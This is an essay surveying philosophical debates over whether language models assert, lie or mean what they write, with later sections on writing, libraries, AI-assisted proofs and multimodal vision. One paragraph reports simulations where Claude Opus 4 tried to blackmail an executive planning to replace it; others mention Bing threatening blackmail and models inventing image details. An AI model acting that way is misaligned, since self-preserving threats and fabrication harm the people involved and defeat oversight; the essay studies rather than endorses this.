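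Some of Williams and Bayne's evidence comes from inside the models. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2024) found directions in two Llama models' internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted the activity along these directions, the models treated false statements as true and vice versa. Williams and Bayne infer that such models have states somewhat like beliefs. The evidence for intentions is weaker. Researchers have found internal states that represent a task, such as translating into Spanish, and can make a model start or stop the task by altering them. Such a state resembles an intention to translate, but it is far from what Grice described, which is a writer intending a reader to recognise the writer's intention.

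Mitchell Green and Jan Michel object that promising and betting don't come in degrees. The example of the toddler is a good reply if the question is about capacities, which plainly develop gradually. It is less helpful in the case of the patient who missed an appointment, because calling the clinic chatbot's reply a proto-assertion doesn't settle whether anyone is accountable for the mistake.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, suggests instead that users play a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character that talks. This explains why chatting feels like conversation. Users can still learn from the game, much as people learn from a scientific instrument. Williams and Bayne object that this view treats chatbots like calculators, except that calculators would be less convincing props. They think chatbots really are closer to human speakers than calculators are.

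### Agency

In *Large Language Models, Agency, and Why Speech Acts are Beyond Them (For Now)* (2024), Reto Gubelmann argues that language models cannot act at all. On Gubelmann's account, using language is normally a kind of action, action requires intentions, and only autonomous organisms have intentions. A language model, by contrast, is a mechanism that serves purposes people have given it. The title includes "for now" because Gubelmann thinks these models have taken a first step towards making themselves agents.

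The argument's weak point is its premise about organisms. A receptionist's purposes at work also come largely from her employer, and she still asserts things. Gubelmann can reply that she has adopted those purposes, while a model has nothing of its own that would let it adopt or refuse the purposes it is given. The argument then depends on what it takes to have purposes of one's own, and being alive is only one possible answer.

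### Causation and other minds

Tiehen (2026) argues in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* that language models can't assert anything because they don't understand causation. On Tiehen's broadly Gricean view, a speaker who asserts something must intend to affect a hearer's beliefs. Tiehen doesn't deny that models have intentions, but argues that they can't have intentions about what anyone believes. Beliefs are states with causes and effects, so on this argument a system that doesn't understand causation has no concept of belief.

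The claim about causation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Church records from Murcia in Spain, covering 1600 to 1836, show that rain was 71 per cent more likely on any given day if the church had held prayers for rain within the past month. The economists who studied the records think drought explains both the prayers and the rain, because people prayed during dry spells, which in that region tended to end in rain.

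A made-up example shows the problem. Suppose that half of all months are dry, and that the church prays in 80 per cent of dry months and 20 per cent of the others. Rain follows 60 per cent of dry months and 30 per cent of the others, whether or not anyone prays. Then

P(rain | prayer) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54

P(rain | do(prayer)) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45

The "do" means that someone intervenes and makes the church pray regardless of the weather. The 0.45 is the overall chance of rain, so the intervention doesn't change it, although prayer is still evidence of rain. Someone who saw only how often prayer and rain occurred together couldn't tell this world from one in which prayer causes rain. Pearl concludes that no system can learn causes from such statistics unless it starts with some causal assumptions. Tiehen applies this to language models, which learn statistics about text.

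Pearl's point about statistics is sound, but it applies less easily to text. A record of rain and prayer is passive data, while the text that models train on also contains reports of experiments and explicit statements about causes, such as the statement that drought explains the pattern in Murcia. People also learn most of what they know about causes from such reports and statements. Tiehen can answer that a reader must already have the concept of a cause to understand them.

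Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) that passive training can teach a system to find causes by experiment. They trained agents only to imitate an expert's experiments. When the agents could later intervene for themselves, they discovered and used causal links that had never appeared in the training data. Language models could also apply a strategy of experimentation to new cases after seeing a few worked examples with explanations.

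Many current models aren't trained only on passive data either. They intervene when reinforcement learning scores their own outputs, and when they work as agents they can change a line of code, run the program and observe what happens. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues (2023), whom Tiehen cites as more optimistic, reported that methods based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 identified which of two variables causes the other with 97 per cent accuracy. This is weaker evidence than the experiments on intervention, because a model may have memorised from its training text that, for example, altitude affects temperature. Together, though, these results make Tiehen's premise doubtful for current assistants.

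Tiehen also has to explain why models do well on tests of reasoning about other minds. In one study, GPT-4 correctly answered 93 per cent of questions about sixth-order beliefs (such as "I know that you believe that I want you to imagine …"), compared with 82 per cent for people. Tiehen replies that a person has to infer someone's pain from behaviour, while the word "pain" appears in the text itself, so a model can learn which words go with it. Tiehen adds that if models really understood minds, they would use that understanding outside tests, for instance by lying or making threats to get what they want, and finds little evidence that they do. Microsoft's Bing did tell a philosopher "I can blackmail you", but Tiehen was unpersuaded because Bing didn't follow up and had no clear goal.

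Simulations that Anthropic published in 2025 provide better evidence of the kind Tiehen asked for, and by Tiehen's standard this evidence counts more than any test score. Models managed email for a fictional company and were given information that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. The threat only makes sense as a way of exploiting his wish to keep the affair secret. This doesn't prove that the model understood him, because the researchers had built the scenario to leave few other options and the model may have been playing a role that the story suggested.

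Tiehen's argument also depends on a theory that speakers must think about other people's minds. Some philosophers hold instead that an assertion expresses the speaker's belief and doesn't require any thought about what the hearer believes. Tiehen accepts that models might assert things if that view is right.

### Respect between speakers

Almotahari bases the case against model assertion on what people in a conversation owe each other. A cooperative speaker has discursive respect, a disposition to consider the other person's goal in the conversation and act on it. In a joint activity that depends on cooperation, each person owes the other this respect in return. If someone asks a lost-looking stranger at a station whether they need help, hears "Yes", and walks off, the stranger has reason to complain.

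Almotahari argues that chatbots can't assert because they lack discursive respect for their users. Assertion, in the sense Almotahari is interested in, passes on knowledge through cooperation that involves such respect. If a chatbot had discursive respect for its users, they would owe it the same, and they would need an excuse for closing the browser tab while it was producing an answer. They need no excuse, because closing the tab doesn't wrong the chatbot.

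However, users may owe chatbots nothing because chatbots can't be harmed, even though they reliably serve the user's goal. Almotahari allows that adults can show discursive respect to small children without expecting it back, because adults and children have unequal roles in the conversation. Almotahari also attributes the missing obligation to chatbots' lack of vulnerability, but holds that a disposition which creates no obligation isn't relevantly like respect. The argument then rests on much the same claim as Butlin and Viebahn's, that nothing is good or bad for a model.

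Almotahari's definition is also narrower than ordinary usage. Small children don't assert in this sense either, and Almotahari accepts that they still pass on knowledge. The conclusion therefore gives the patient no reason to distrust the clinic's chatbot, but it does mean that the patient should treat the reply more like an instrument reading than like a person's word.

### Words and the norms they follow

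Green argues in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* that a model's words can have meaning even if the model doesn't assert anything. The argument uses another of Austin's terms, the phatic act, which is uttering words as words of a language and in line with its grammar. Someone who knows no Swahili vocabulary can still say "Mbwa anabweka" while knowing that the first word is a noun and the second a verb. That person has performed a phatic act, and the sentence still means that the dog barks. Dust that happened to settle into the same shapes would not form words, because grammar would have played no part in arranging it.

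Green concludes that language models perform at least phatic acts, because they are highly sensitive to grammar. Green was replying to the philosopher Steffen Koch, who argued that names in model output refer to things because a causal chain connects them to earlier uses of the name. Green thinks Koch's account is needlessly controversial and that the phatic act covers all words, including "not" and "every". Green takes no position on whether models perform illocutionary acts.

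This is a good answer to critics who infer that a text is meaningless because nobody meant to communicate anything by it. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) defends the extreme version of that view. If that version were right, the chatbot's reply about Tuesday couldn't even be false, and it would be hard to explain why a patient who read it and turned up on the wrong day had been misinformed.

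Leighton thinks that much of the dispute arises because theorists require models to satisfy their favourite theory of meaning before counting the outputs as meaningful. A theory that requires the intentions Grice described excludes models from the start, while one based on how sentences support inferences and respond to correction includes them. In one of Leighton's examples, a user asks what Paris is known for, and the model names the Eiffel Tower. When the user explains that they meant Paris, Texas, the model apologises and describes that city instead. Leighton calls this norm-sensitivity, meaning that the output follows the rules of conversation and changes when a user points out a mistake.

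Norm-responsibility, by contrast, requires treating a claim as one's own commitment. Leighton argues that models lack it entirely. If a user corrects a model about Australia's capital, it may repeat the mistake in a new conversation. Adding a memory doesn't solve this, because a model can retrieve an old statement without feeling bound by it. Leighton is probably right about ordinary chatbots, but says little about how to recognise a system that did feel bound. Given Marks and Tegmark's experiments, Leighton's claim that models have no beliefs also needs more defence.

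The philosopher Neri Marsili similarly proposes that artificial utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees. The question is still about more than words. A patient's lawyer wants to know who is responsible for a false statement, while a linguist wants to know whether the statement has a meaning. They can reasonably use different definitions, as long as neither treats the other's answer as an answer to their own question.

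### Mistakes, bullshit and lies

A lie is usually an assertion that the speaker believes to be false and makes to deceive, so false output alone is not a lie. In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguishes liars, who care about the truth enough to hide it, from bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true.

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied this idea to chatbots in *ChatGPT Is Bullshit* (2024). They object to calling false outputs "hallucinations", because the word suggests that the system misperceived something while trying to report the truth. They distinguish "hard" bullshit, which is meant to mislead people about what the speaker is trying to do, from "soft" bullshit, which involves no such intention. They argue that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, because the system is designed to produce text that looks like human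 writing. They think it may also be hard bullshit, depending on whether ChatGPT has intentions or its design can take their place.

*Measuring Bullshit in the Language Games played by ChatGPT* (Trevisan, Giddens and colleagues, 2024) uses statistical text analysis to develop a similar view. But Frankfurt's definition concerns the speaker's attitude, and word statistics describe only the text, which can be windy when the writer is careful or plain when the writer is bullshitting. Almotahari thinks even calling models bullshitters may be too generous, because a human bullshitter knows that statements ought to be true and ignores this.

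How well the label fits depends on how developers trained the model and what they connected it to. Indifference to truth fairly describes a base model's training objective, although the model may still learn many truths because they help it predict text. Training that rewards only answers that a program has verified depends on truth. Training on human ratings is in between, because raters prefer correct answers but can like wrong ones that sound good.

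The appointment can illustrate the different faults. Suppose the real date is Wednesday.

- The clinic's chatbot retrieves the diary entry for another patient with the same surname and outputs "Tuesday". This is a mistake.
- A chatbot with no diary outputs "Tuesday" because replies to such questions usually name a day. This fits soft bullshit.
- The chatbot retrieves the correct entry, its internal states represent Wednesday as the true date, and it outputs "Tuesday" because it has learned that filling empty slots earns a reward. This comes closest to a lie.
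- The clinic's manager writes a system prompt telling the chatbot to give patients a false date. Here the manager is deceiving the patients, whatever one thinks of the chatbot.

A patient who reads a false statement from a language model sees the same sentence whether it is a mistake or something like a lie. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know what information the system had, what its internal states represented, and whether the false output served some aim across different situations. For some purposes, a system that outputs a falsehood to reach a goal is worrying enough, whether or not this counts as lying.

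### The company as the speaker

If a chatbot can't take responsibility for what it produces, perhaps someone else is speaking through it. The philosopher Philip Nickel proposed this in 2013, comparing a machine to an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour. She says the words, but he is responsible for the request. Green and Michel similarly regard a police department as the speaker when it uses an AI system to issue traffic fines.

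The tribunal decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) illustrates this. In 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to its reply, he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the reply linked to, didn't allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay the difference.

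Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the site was less reliable than another. The tribunal awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

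The tribunal asked whether the company owed its customer a duty of care, whether the information was wrong because the company was negligent, and whether the customer reasonably relied on it. It didn't have to decide whether a chatbot can assert anything, or what kind of software this one was. Answering the same three questions would settle most disputes over the dental appointment. Whether a constitution protects a model's output as speech is a separate question.

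The company view has some problems as a theory of who is speaking. Williams and Bayne note that nobody at the company wrote or approved the sentence. Butlin and Viebahn distinguish two kinds of spokesperson. One only reads out a script, whereas a chatbot composes new replies. The other decides how to represent the principal's views, which requires the same abilities whose absence led people to look for a speaker other than the chatbot. Air Canada was responsible for a sentence that it hadn't intended and that contradicted its policy, so a company can be legally responsible for a statement it didn't mean in Grice's sense.

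Löhr accepts the company view for shopping but not for conversation. If someone orders chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and gets socks, Amazon owes them the chocolate. Löhr then imagines a future Alexa that learns from its user. It promises to buy a new product but doesn't. Technicians find nothing wrong, because the system is supposed to learn from its errors. Amazon can't explain the failure, and Alexa can't be held responsible for it. Löhr calls this a "speech act responsibility gap" and would fill it by widening the notion of responsibility to include the chatbot.

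That seems to leave the user worse off. Amazon chose to sell a product whose output includes promises, and it could pay for the ones that fail, restrict them or warn users not to rely on them. Holding Alexa responsible would compensate nobody. Löhr has a point about the personal side of speech, since a refund from Amazon isn't an apology from whoever broke the promise. But there may be nobody to apologise if nobody broke a promise in that personal sense.

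A language model on its own lacks some of what promising requires. A column in Communications of the ACM describes promises as events in a relationship that create expectations about what someone will do, and concludes that language models can't make commitments. A chatbot that outputs "I promise to be more careful" may keep no record of those words after the conversation ends. But if a clinic's chatbot outputs "We will hold Tuesday at ten for you" and a tool call enters the booking, the patient has an appointment that the clinic can honour, even if the model has promised nothing.

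This solution works only if a person or organisation is responsible for the text, and readers can't always tell whether one is. Srivastava (2025) warns in *Large Language Models Threaten Language's Epistemic and Communicative Foundations* that large-scale text generation erodes accountability and obscures who wrote what. In *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, the philosopher Chris Cousens considers promises, orders and job offers sent by email. If a speech act needs a speaker's intention, and a model may have written the email, the recipient can no longer be sure they have received an offer. Cousens would instead define the act by what the message adds to the "conversational score", the running record of what the people in an exchange have committed themselves to. On that view, a job offer sent from a manager's account is an offer even if a model drafted it and the manager never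 read it.

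## Writing as an alternative comparison

Several authors think writing is a better comparison for language models than speech, for two reasons. Most models learned from writing, and people are used to letters, notices and contracts that take effect while their writer is absent. A job offer that a model drafted and a manager never read is therefore less strange as a document than as speech.

*The limitations of large language models for understanding human language and cognition* points out that written text is only a part of human language. Of the 7,168 living languages in the reference work Ethnologue, 4,178 have a writing system, and no sign language has one in wide use. Children pick up a spoken or signed language from the people around them, but people have to invent writing systems and teach them. A text-only model therefore learns from what literate people wrote, mostly for readers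 who weren't present.

### From Plato to Derrida

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates complains that written words seem to speak with intelligence, but if you question them they "always say only one and the same thing". The philosopher David Gunkel, in *Does Writing have a Future?*, takes this to mean that people already understood writing as a form of artificial intelligence.

Only half of the complaint about writing applies to a chatbot. Its text can seem more intelligent than it is, but unlike a scroll, a chatbot can rephrase a point when a user asks and withdraw a claim when a user objects. The remaining worry is whether anything supports its answers. If a chatbot has guessed the day of an appointment, the patient can question it and get a new sentence each time, even though nobody has checked the diary.

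Walter Ong, a scholar of oral and written culture, called writing a technology that needs tools and, unlike natural speech, is "completely artificial". If that is right, being artificial can't disqualify a model's output as language, because it would disqualify books too. But critics of language models mostly object that nobody means the words a model produces.

Gunkel traces this objection to Aristotle's ranking of speech above writing. Aristotle held that things produce experiences in the mind, that spoken words are symbols of those experiences, and that written words are symbols of the spoken ones, which puts writing furthest from thought. The philosopher Jacques Derrida argued that this tradition, known as logocentrism, favours the voice because it seems to be in direct contact with the mind. According to Gunkel, critics apply Aristotle's ranking without defending it when they complain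 that a model has no living voice and no access to the things it mentions.

Gunkel's alternative draws on the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who held that signs get their meaning from their differences from other signs. A dictionary works this way, since looking up a word leads only to more words. The alternative also draws on the critic Roland Barthes, who argued that a text gets its unity from its reader, not its author. On this view, a model's text has meaning, which arises when somebody reads it.

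This answers critics whose only argument is the ranking, but it is weaker as an explanation of where meaning comes from. A dictionary helps only people who already know some of the words. And if a reader's interpretation is enough to give a text meaning, it is hard to say why the text doesn't mean whatever a reader sees in it. In *On the Calculation of Meaning, or Doing Words without Things* (2026), the media theorist Mercedes Bunz also draws on literary theory, but argues more cautiously that language models calculate meaning in a fundamentally different way from people, although the results can look alike.

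Having an absent author is also different from having no author. In slides for a talk, Bender (2024) quotes the philosopher Paul Ricœur, who thought that writing leaves the tie between speaker and discourse "not abolished, but distended and complicated". A letter from someone who has since died still had a writer. Writing can work without its author present, but that doesn't show that it would work if it had never had an author.

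### The poem on the beach

In "Against Theory" (1982), the literary critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels argue that marks made without intention only resemble words. They imagine someone walking on a beach who finds the first stanza of Wordsworth's "A Slumber Did My Spirit Seal" in the sand. Then a wave washes up and leaves the second stanza below it. Either something capable of intentions produced the marks, such as a living sea or Wordsworth's ghost, or they are an accident of erosion. If they are an accident, Knapp and Michaels conclude, there is nothing to interpret, because a text's meaning is just what its author intended.

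Siraganian (2021), in *Against Theory, now with bots!*, revived the argument to oppose two legal scholars, Ronald Collins and David Skover, who had argued that free-speech protection should cover computer output because its receivers find it meaningful. Siraganian also answers the critic Toril Moi, who objects that anyone who came across the poem would immediately recognise the words and couldn't turn them back into mere marks. Siraganian replies that a person who reads the marks as words has already assumed an intention, whatever they believe they are doing.

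That may be true of readers, but people can assume an author out of habit and be wrong. A variant by the critic Stanley Fish is easier to test. In his example, a rock seems to have the word "help" carved into it. Fish says you lose all interest in interpreting the marks once you decide that erosion made them. Chatbot users, however, keep interpreting text that they know a model produced. They ask what the third step in a set of instructions means and complain if it contradicts the first. Fish could answer that they are only treating the text as an instrument, but they ask the model what it meant, which people don't do with instruments such as thermometers.

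Knapp and Michaels also claim less about computers than people often suppose. They asked whether computers can speak, and answered that "the only real issue is whether computers are capable of intentions". Siraganian accepts that this is an empirical question and thought in 2021 that the answer still seemed to be no. The wave poem therefore supports only the conditional claim that a model's output isn't language if nothing with intentions produced it, and even this depends on equating meaning with intention. Bewes rejects that equation in *What if?*, holding that an author's intentions contribute to what a work means without determining it. Toni Morrison, for example, showed that the history of African Americans is legible in Edgar Allan Poe's work whether or not Poe intended it.

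*Critical Inquiry*, the journal that published "Against Theory", returned to the essay in 2023 in a forum on AI. Katz (2023), in *Presence in Language Learning Models*, finds the choice limiting, because Knapp and Michaels's position only allows one to say that ChatGPT's texts aren't really texts. Katz also doubts that intention is as simple as they suggest. A student writing an essay mainly intends to complete the assignment and get a good grade. The student makes an argument that they imagine the teacher will like, and might not recognise the teacher's best reading of it. Fine-tuning a model on raters' preferences is similar, although the model may have no intention comparable to the student's intention to pass.

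In *The Empirical Triumph of Theory*, a contribution to the forum, Underwood (2023) argues that language models vindicate the theorists whom Knapp and Michaels opposed. Barthes and Michel Foucault had treated language as a collective system that shapes what individuals can say, and language models imitate a huge body of writing instead of a mind. However, Underwood adds that if authors mattered as little as Barthes claimed, training a model to predict the next word would have been enough. Developers got better results by also training it to distinguish its own words from a user's, which gave it something like what Foucault called an "author-function". The analogy with authorless writing therefore fits a fine-tuned assistant less well than the base model it came from.

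The comparison with the waves has a simpler fault. The waves would have left the same marks if Wordsworth had never lived, so the marks match his poem only by luck. Interpreting them seems pointless because of that luck. This reason doesn't apply to a language model's sentences, which depend on what people wrote.

### Libraries and librarians

If a model's text gets its meaning from the people who wrote the training text, the model may be more like a medium that carries writing to readers than like a writer. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has long argued for this view. In a blog post, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2025) defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass from mind to mind, as writing, printing and sound recording do, and calls language models a new form of information retrieval.

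*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the fullest statement of this comparison. It compares large models to libraries and print, and also to markets and bureaucracies. A market price compresses a vast amount of information about who wants what into one usable number, losing most of the detail. A model similarly compresses a body of text too big for anyone to read. It can also rework the material, for instance by turning ornate prose into plain language. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's drafts.

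The comparison with writing is mostly about the social role of models, and it raises questions that are easy to miss when models are compared to speakers. Farrell and colleagues ask whether models will make culture more uniform, since they are most accurate about what is common in their training data. They also ask who will profit, because distributors of information gain when they can get it cheaply from the people who produce it. They expect models to need new institutions, just as print led to libel law and peer review.

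They go further and say it is a mistake to see large models as intelligent agents at all. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, also argue that anyone who expects large models to develop into agents with motives of their own is making a category error. This conclusion doesn't follow from the comparison. A town clerk is part of a bureaucracy and is also an agent, so a system could serve as a cultural technology and also have goals.

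Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, test the library view, which they call bibliotechnism, on the narrower question of how a model's words refer to anything. If a model has no beliefs, desires or intentions, its words can have only derivative meaning, inherited from text that people wrote. A photocopy has this kind of meaning even if nobody meant to make it, as when a loose page blows into a faulty machine. Models also produce sentences nobody has written before, which poses a difficulty for the view. Lederman and Mahowald solve it by looking at what each process preserves.

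| Process | What it takes from human text | Is a new sentence meaningful? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wind or waves in sand | Nothing | No |
| A program that draws single words at random | The words | No, even if they happen to form a sentence |
| A program that replaces the name in a human sentence | The words and the sentence's structure | Yes, though it may be false |
| A language model | The words and the intelligibility of the whole | Yes |

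Their rough test is to ask what would happen if the input were different. A model trained on gibberish would presumably output gibberish, so how intelligible its output is depends on how intelligible its training text was. This explains, without crediting the model with a mind, why its text differs from the poem on the beach.

Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for their own solution. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and give facts about them under the new name. The model described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet defending the third estate, sat on the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had ever called him that, so the name can't have inherited its reference from the training text.

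A defender of the library view can look elsewhere for a human source, most likely to the person who wrote the prompt or the person who reads the answer. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the name would still refer to Robespierre if a random process had generated the same prompt. They find the appeal to readers more promising, but object that a reader would understand a sentence in wind-blown sand equally well, even though that sentence means nothing. The first reply depends on a firm intuition about a situation that hardly ever arises. In the actual case, the user asked for a made-up name and intended it to stand for somebody, which seems enough to fix the reference.

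Lederman and Mahowald prefer a simpler explanation, that the model intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. They rely on interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Saying that someone wants coffee predicts what they will do far more simply than a description of their cells, whereas saying that an apple wants to reach the ground adds nothing to the explanation from gravity and predicts less. They argue that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become somewhat more confident that models have intentions, though they don't claim to have established interpretationism itself. This modest conclusion rests on one worked example and on a second task, naming parts of newly drawn pictures, which they assumed models could do.

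### Can a system trained on human writing surpass the writers?

A library can't contain a proof that nobody has written, but Farrell and colleagues don't quite say that a model trained on human writing can't exceed the people who wrote it. Their comparison with markets suggests that it could, because a price can reflect more than any buyer or seller knows. However, they expect models to be least accurate in situations that are rare in the training data or entirely new.

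In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that predicting a text can take more ability than producing it. He imagines a list on the web in which each entry gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves, such as "8,633, 89, 97". The writer of that entry picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them, but a predictor sees 8,633 first and has to find a factor in order to give "89" a high probability. This takes little work when the primes are small. When they are hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply them in an instant, but nobody has published a practical way to recover them from the product. The results section of a scientific paper poses a similar problem, because its writer only had to record what happened, while a predictor would have to work it out.

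So the training task can reward abilities beyond those of the writers. A model still may not surpass them, because training penalizes bad predictions without supplying a method for making good ones. A model that can't factor the number spreads its probability over many candidates and incurs a higher loss. A base model also might not display an ability it has acquired. If the text so far looks like a weak student's homework, the best prediction includes the student's mistakes. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the related point that people are also predictors at one level of description, since they predict what they will sense next. Few would conclude from this that people can do nothing else.

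A model that only imitates writers can still be more accurate than the individual writers it imitates. Suppose that writers get a certain kind of sum right 60 per cent of the time and that their mistakes are scattered over many different numbers. A model that matches them exactly will also be right 60 per cent of the time if it samples at temperature 1. Near temperature zero, it always outputs the most common answer, which is the correct one. This works only when no single mistake is more common than the correct answer. If most writers share a misconception, a low temperature makes the model repeat it every time.

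Training on checked answers removes the dependence on what people wrote. The model generates many attempts at a problem, a program marks each one as right or wrong, and the training makes the successful attempts more probable. Nobody needs to have written the winning solution. The limits are now whether a program can recognise a correct answer and whether the model ever stumbles on one. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

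1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is one in a thousand, then a hundred attempts give about a 0.10 chance of at least one success, and three thousand give about 0.95. If p is zero, more attempts don't help. Learning from human text matters because it can raise p above zero, and the model can then use the checker to learn things its sources never contained.

Mathematics suits this method well because software can check a proof line by line. Models also produced the clearest evidence against the cap in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found working with the company's model Claude. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) explains that the hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, tightly limits how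 far the number of primes below a given value can differ from a standard estimate.

Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments, as a library of 17 million lines. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, certified it after four checks:

- The statement was the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which experts in number theory had vetted.
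- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same proof file.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, including some that third parties had written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

No human author had proved the hypothesis, so no training text can have contained a proof of it. A model that learned from human writing helped produce something none of its sources contained. Such systems can therefore do more than repeat what people have already written.

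It is harder to say how much of the achievement belongs to the model. Claude had tried and failed to resolve the hypothesis earlier in the year. In August, Anthropic reported that the attempt had unintentionally led to a new result, which Claude wrote up, recommending that a human number theorist validate it. The November proof took months of expert guidance. Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

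Other results of 2026 needed less help. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that contrasts Alpöge's work with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. In July, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, and several independent mathematicians verified the disproof, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It had formulated the results fully in Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

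The Riemann proof recombines existing work. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta* that it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. A defender of the library view can call this retrieval, but human proofs also build on earlier ones, so most of mathematics would then count as retrieval too. The comparison with libraries and markets can still accurately describe where the models' material came from and whom they serve, but it can't be used to predict how capable they will become.

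These results don't show how much of the performance came from predicting text and how much from training on checked answers. They also come from a field where answers can be checked unusually well. No program can certify that a novel is good or that a policy is wise, so training in those fields has to rely on raters' opinions. The argument for a cap still partly applies there, but the limit would be the raters' judgement rather than the original writers' skill, and people can often recognise better work than they can produce.

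The Riemann proof is an odd case of writing. Alpöge released no paper with the code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks the code is probably longer than all the Lean humans have ever written. The checkers let mathematicians rely on the proof before any of them has understood the argument. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling its ideas to take years.

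## What a multimodal model does with an image, and how far this resembles sight

Reading a letter and looking at a photograph are quite different activities for a person, but they are nearly the same for a multimodal model, which takes in images as well as text. Software turns the photograph into a series of vectors (lists of numbers) and puts them next to the vectors for the words, and the network predicts the next token as it does with text alone. People call this seeing, and they assume that a model that correctly describes an X-ray must have looked at it.

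### From pixels to tokens

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design of a multimodal model, which joins a vision encoder to a language model. The encoder cuts the image into square patches and computes a vector for each. A projector, a smaller trained component, converts these vectors into the form of the language model's embeddings. In the models the paper studies, the converted vectors go in front of the user's question, and the language model processes the whole sequence.

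The number of patches depends on the size of the image. If the image is 336 pixels square and each patch is 14 pixels square, there are

(336 / 14) × (336 / 14) = 24 × 24 = 576 patches

Each patch has 14 × 14 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the encoder starts from 588 numbers per patch. A photograph of 1,344 by 1,008 pixels gives 96 × 72, or 6,912 patches. Some models merge each block of four neighbouring patches into one vector, which leaves 1,728 vectors, about as many as the tokens in an English text of 1,300 words.

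One patch may contain part of an ear and some of the wall behind it, so the encoder has to combine many patches before anything in its output corresponds to a cat. In the standard design, the encoder does this without access to the user's question, so the language model receives the same vectors whether the user asks what colour the cat is or how many whiskers it has.

Human sight starts with much less detail. Only a small area at the centre of the retina resolves fine detail, and it covers roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length. People make up for this by moving their eyes several times a second. *The Human Visual System Can Inspire New Interaction Paradigms for LLMs* (Robinson and Lawrence, 2025) draws on a line of research which holds that people go back to the scene whenever they need something from it, instead of building a detailed picture in their heads. The neuroscientist Donald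 MacKay compared the eye to a giant hand that samples the outside world. This account explains change blindness, in which people miss a large change to a picture if a brief flicker hides the moment it happens.

A multimodal model usually receives the whole image once, equally sharp everywhere. Its layers can give some patches more weight than others depending on the question. This is a little like looking at one part of a scene, but it adds no new detail, whereas a person who can't read a sign can walk closer. Human sight is also continuous and guides movement, which changes what the eyes receive, while a chatbot's reply doesn't change the photograph. Software can narrow this gap by letting a model crop and enlarge part of an image before it answers.

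### Visual questions without the images

Since the processes differ so much, any claim that models see has to rest on what they can do with an image. Developers measure this with benchmarks, standard sets of questions for comparing models. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested what the benchmarks measure by removing the images.

Asadi and colleagues first wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, and sent them with no image attached to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described visual details over 60 per cent of the time, with no sign of doubt. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and said a crowd contained exactly 98 people. Asked which tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. The researchers call such a description a mirage.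 When they added an instruction to rely on the visual evidence, which is common in evaluations, most models produced mirages 90 to 100 per cent of the time.

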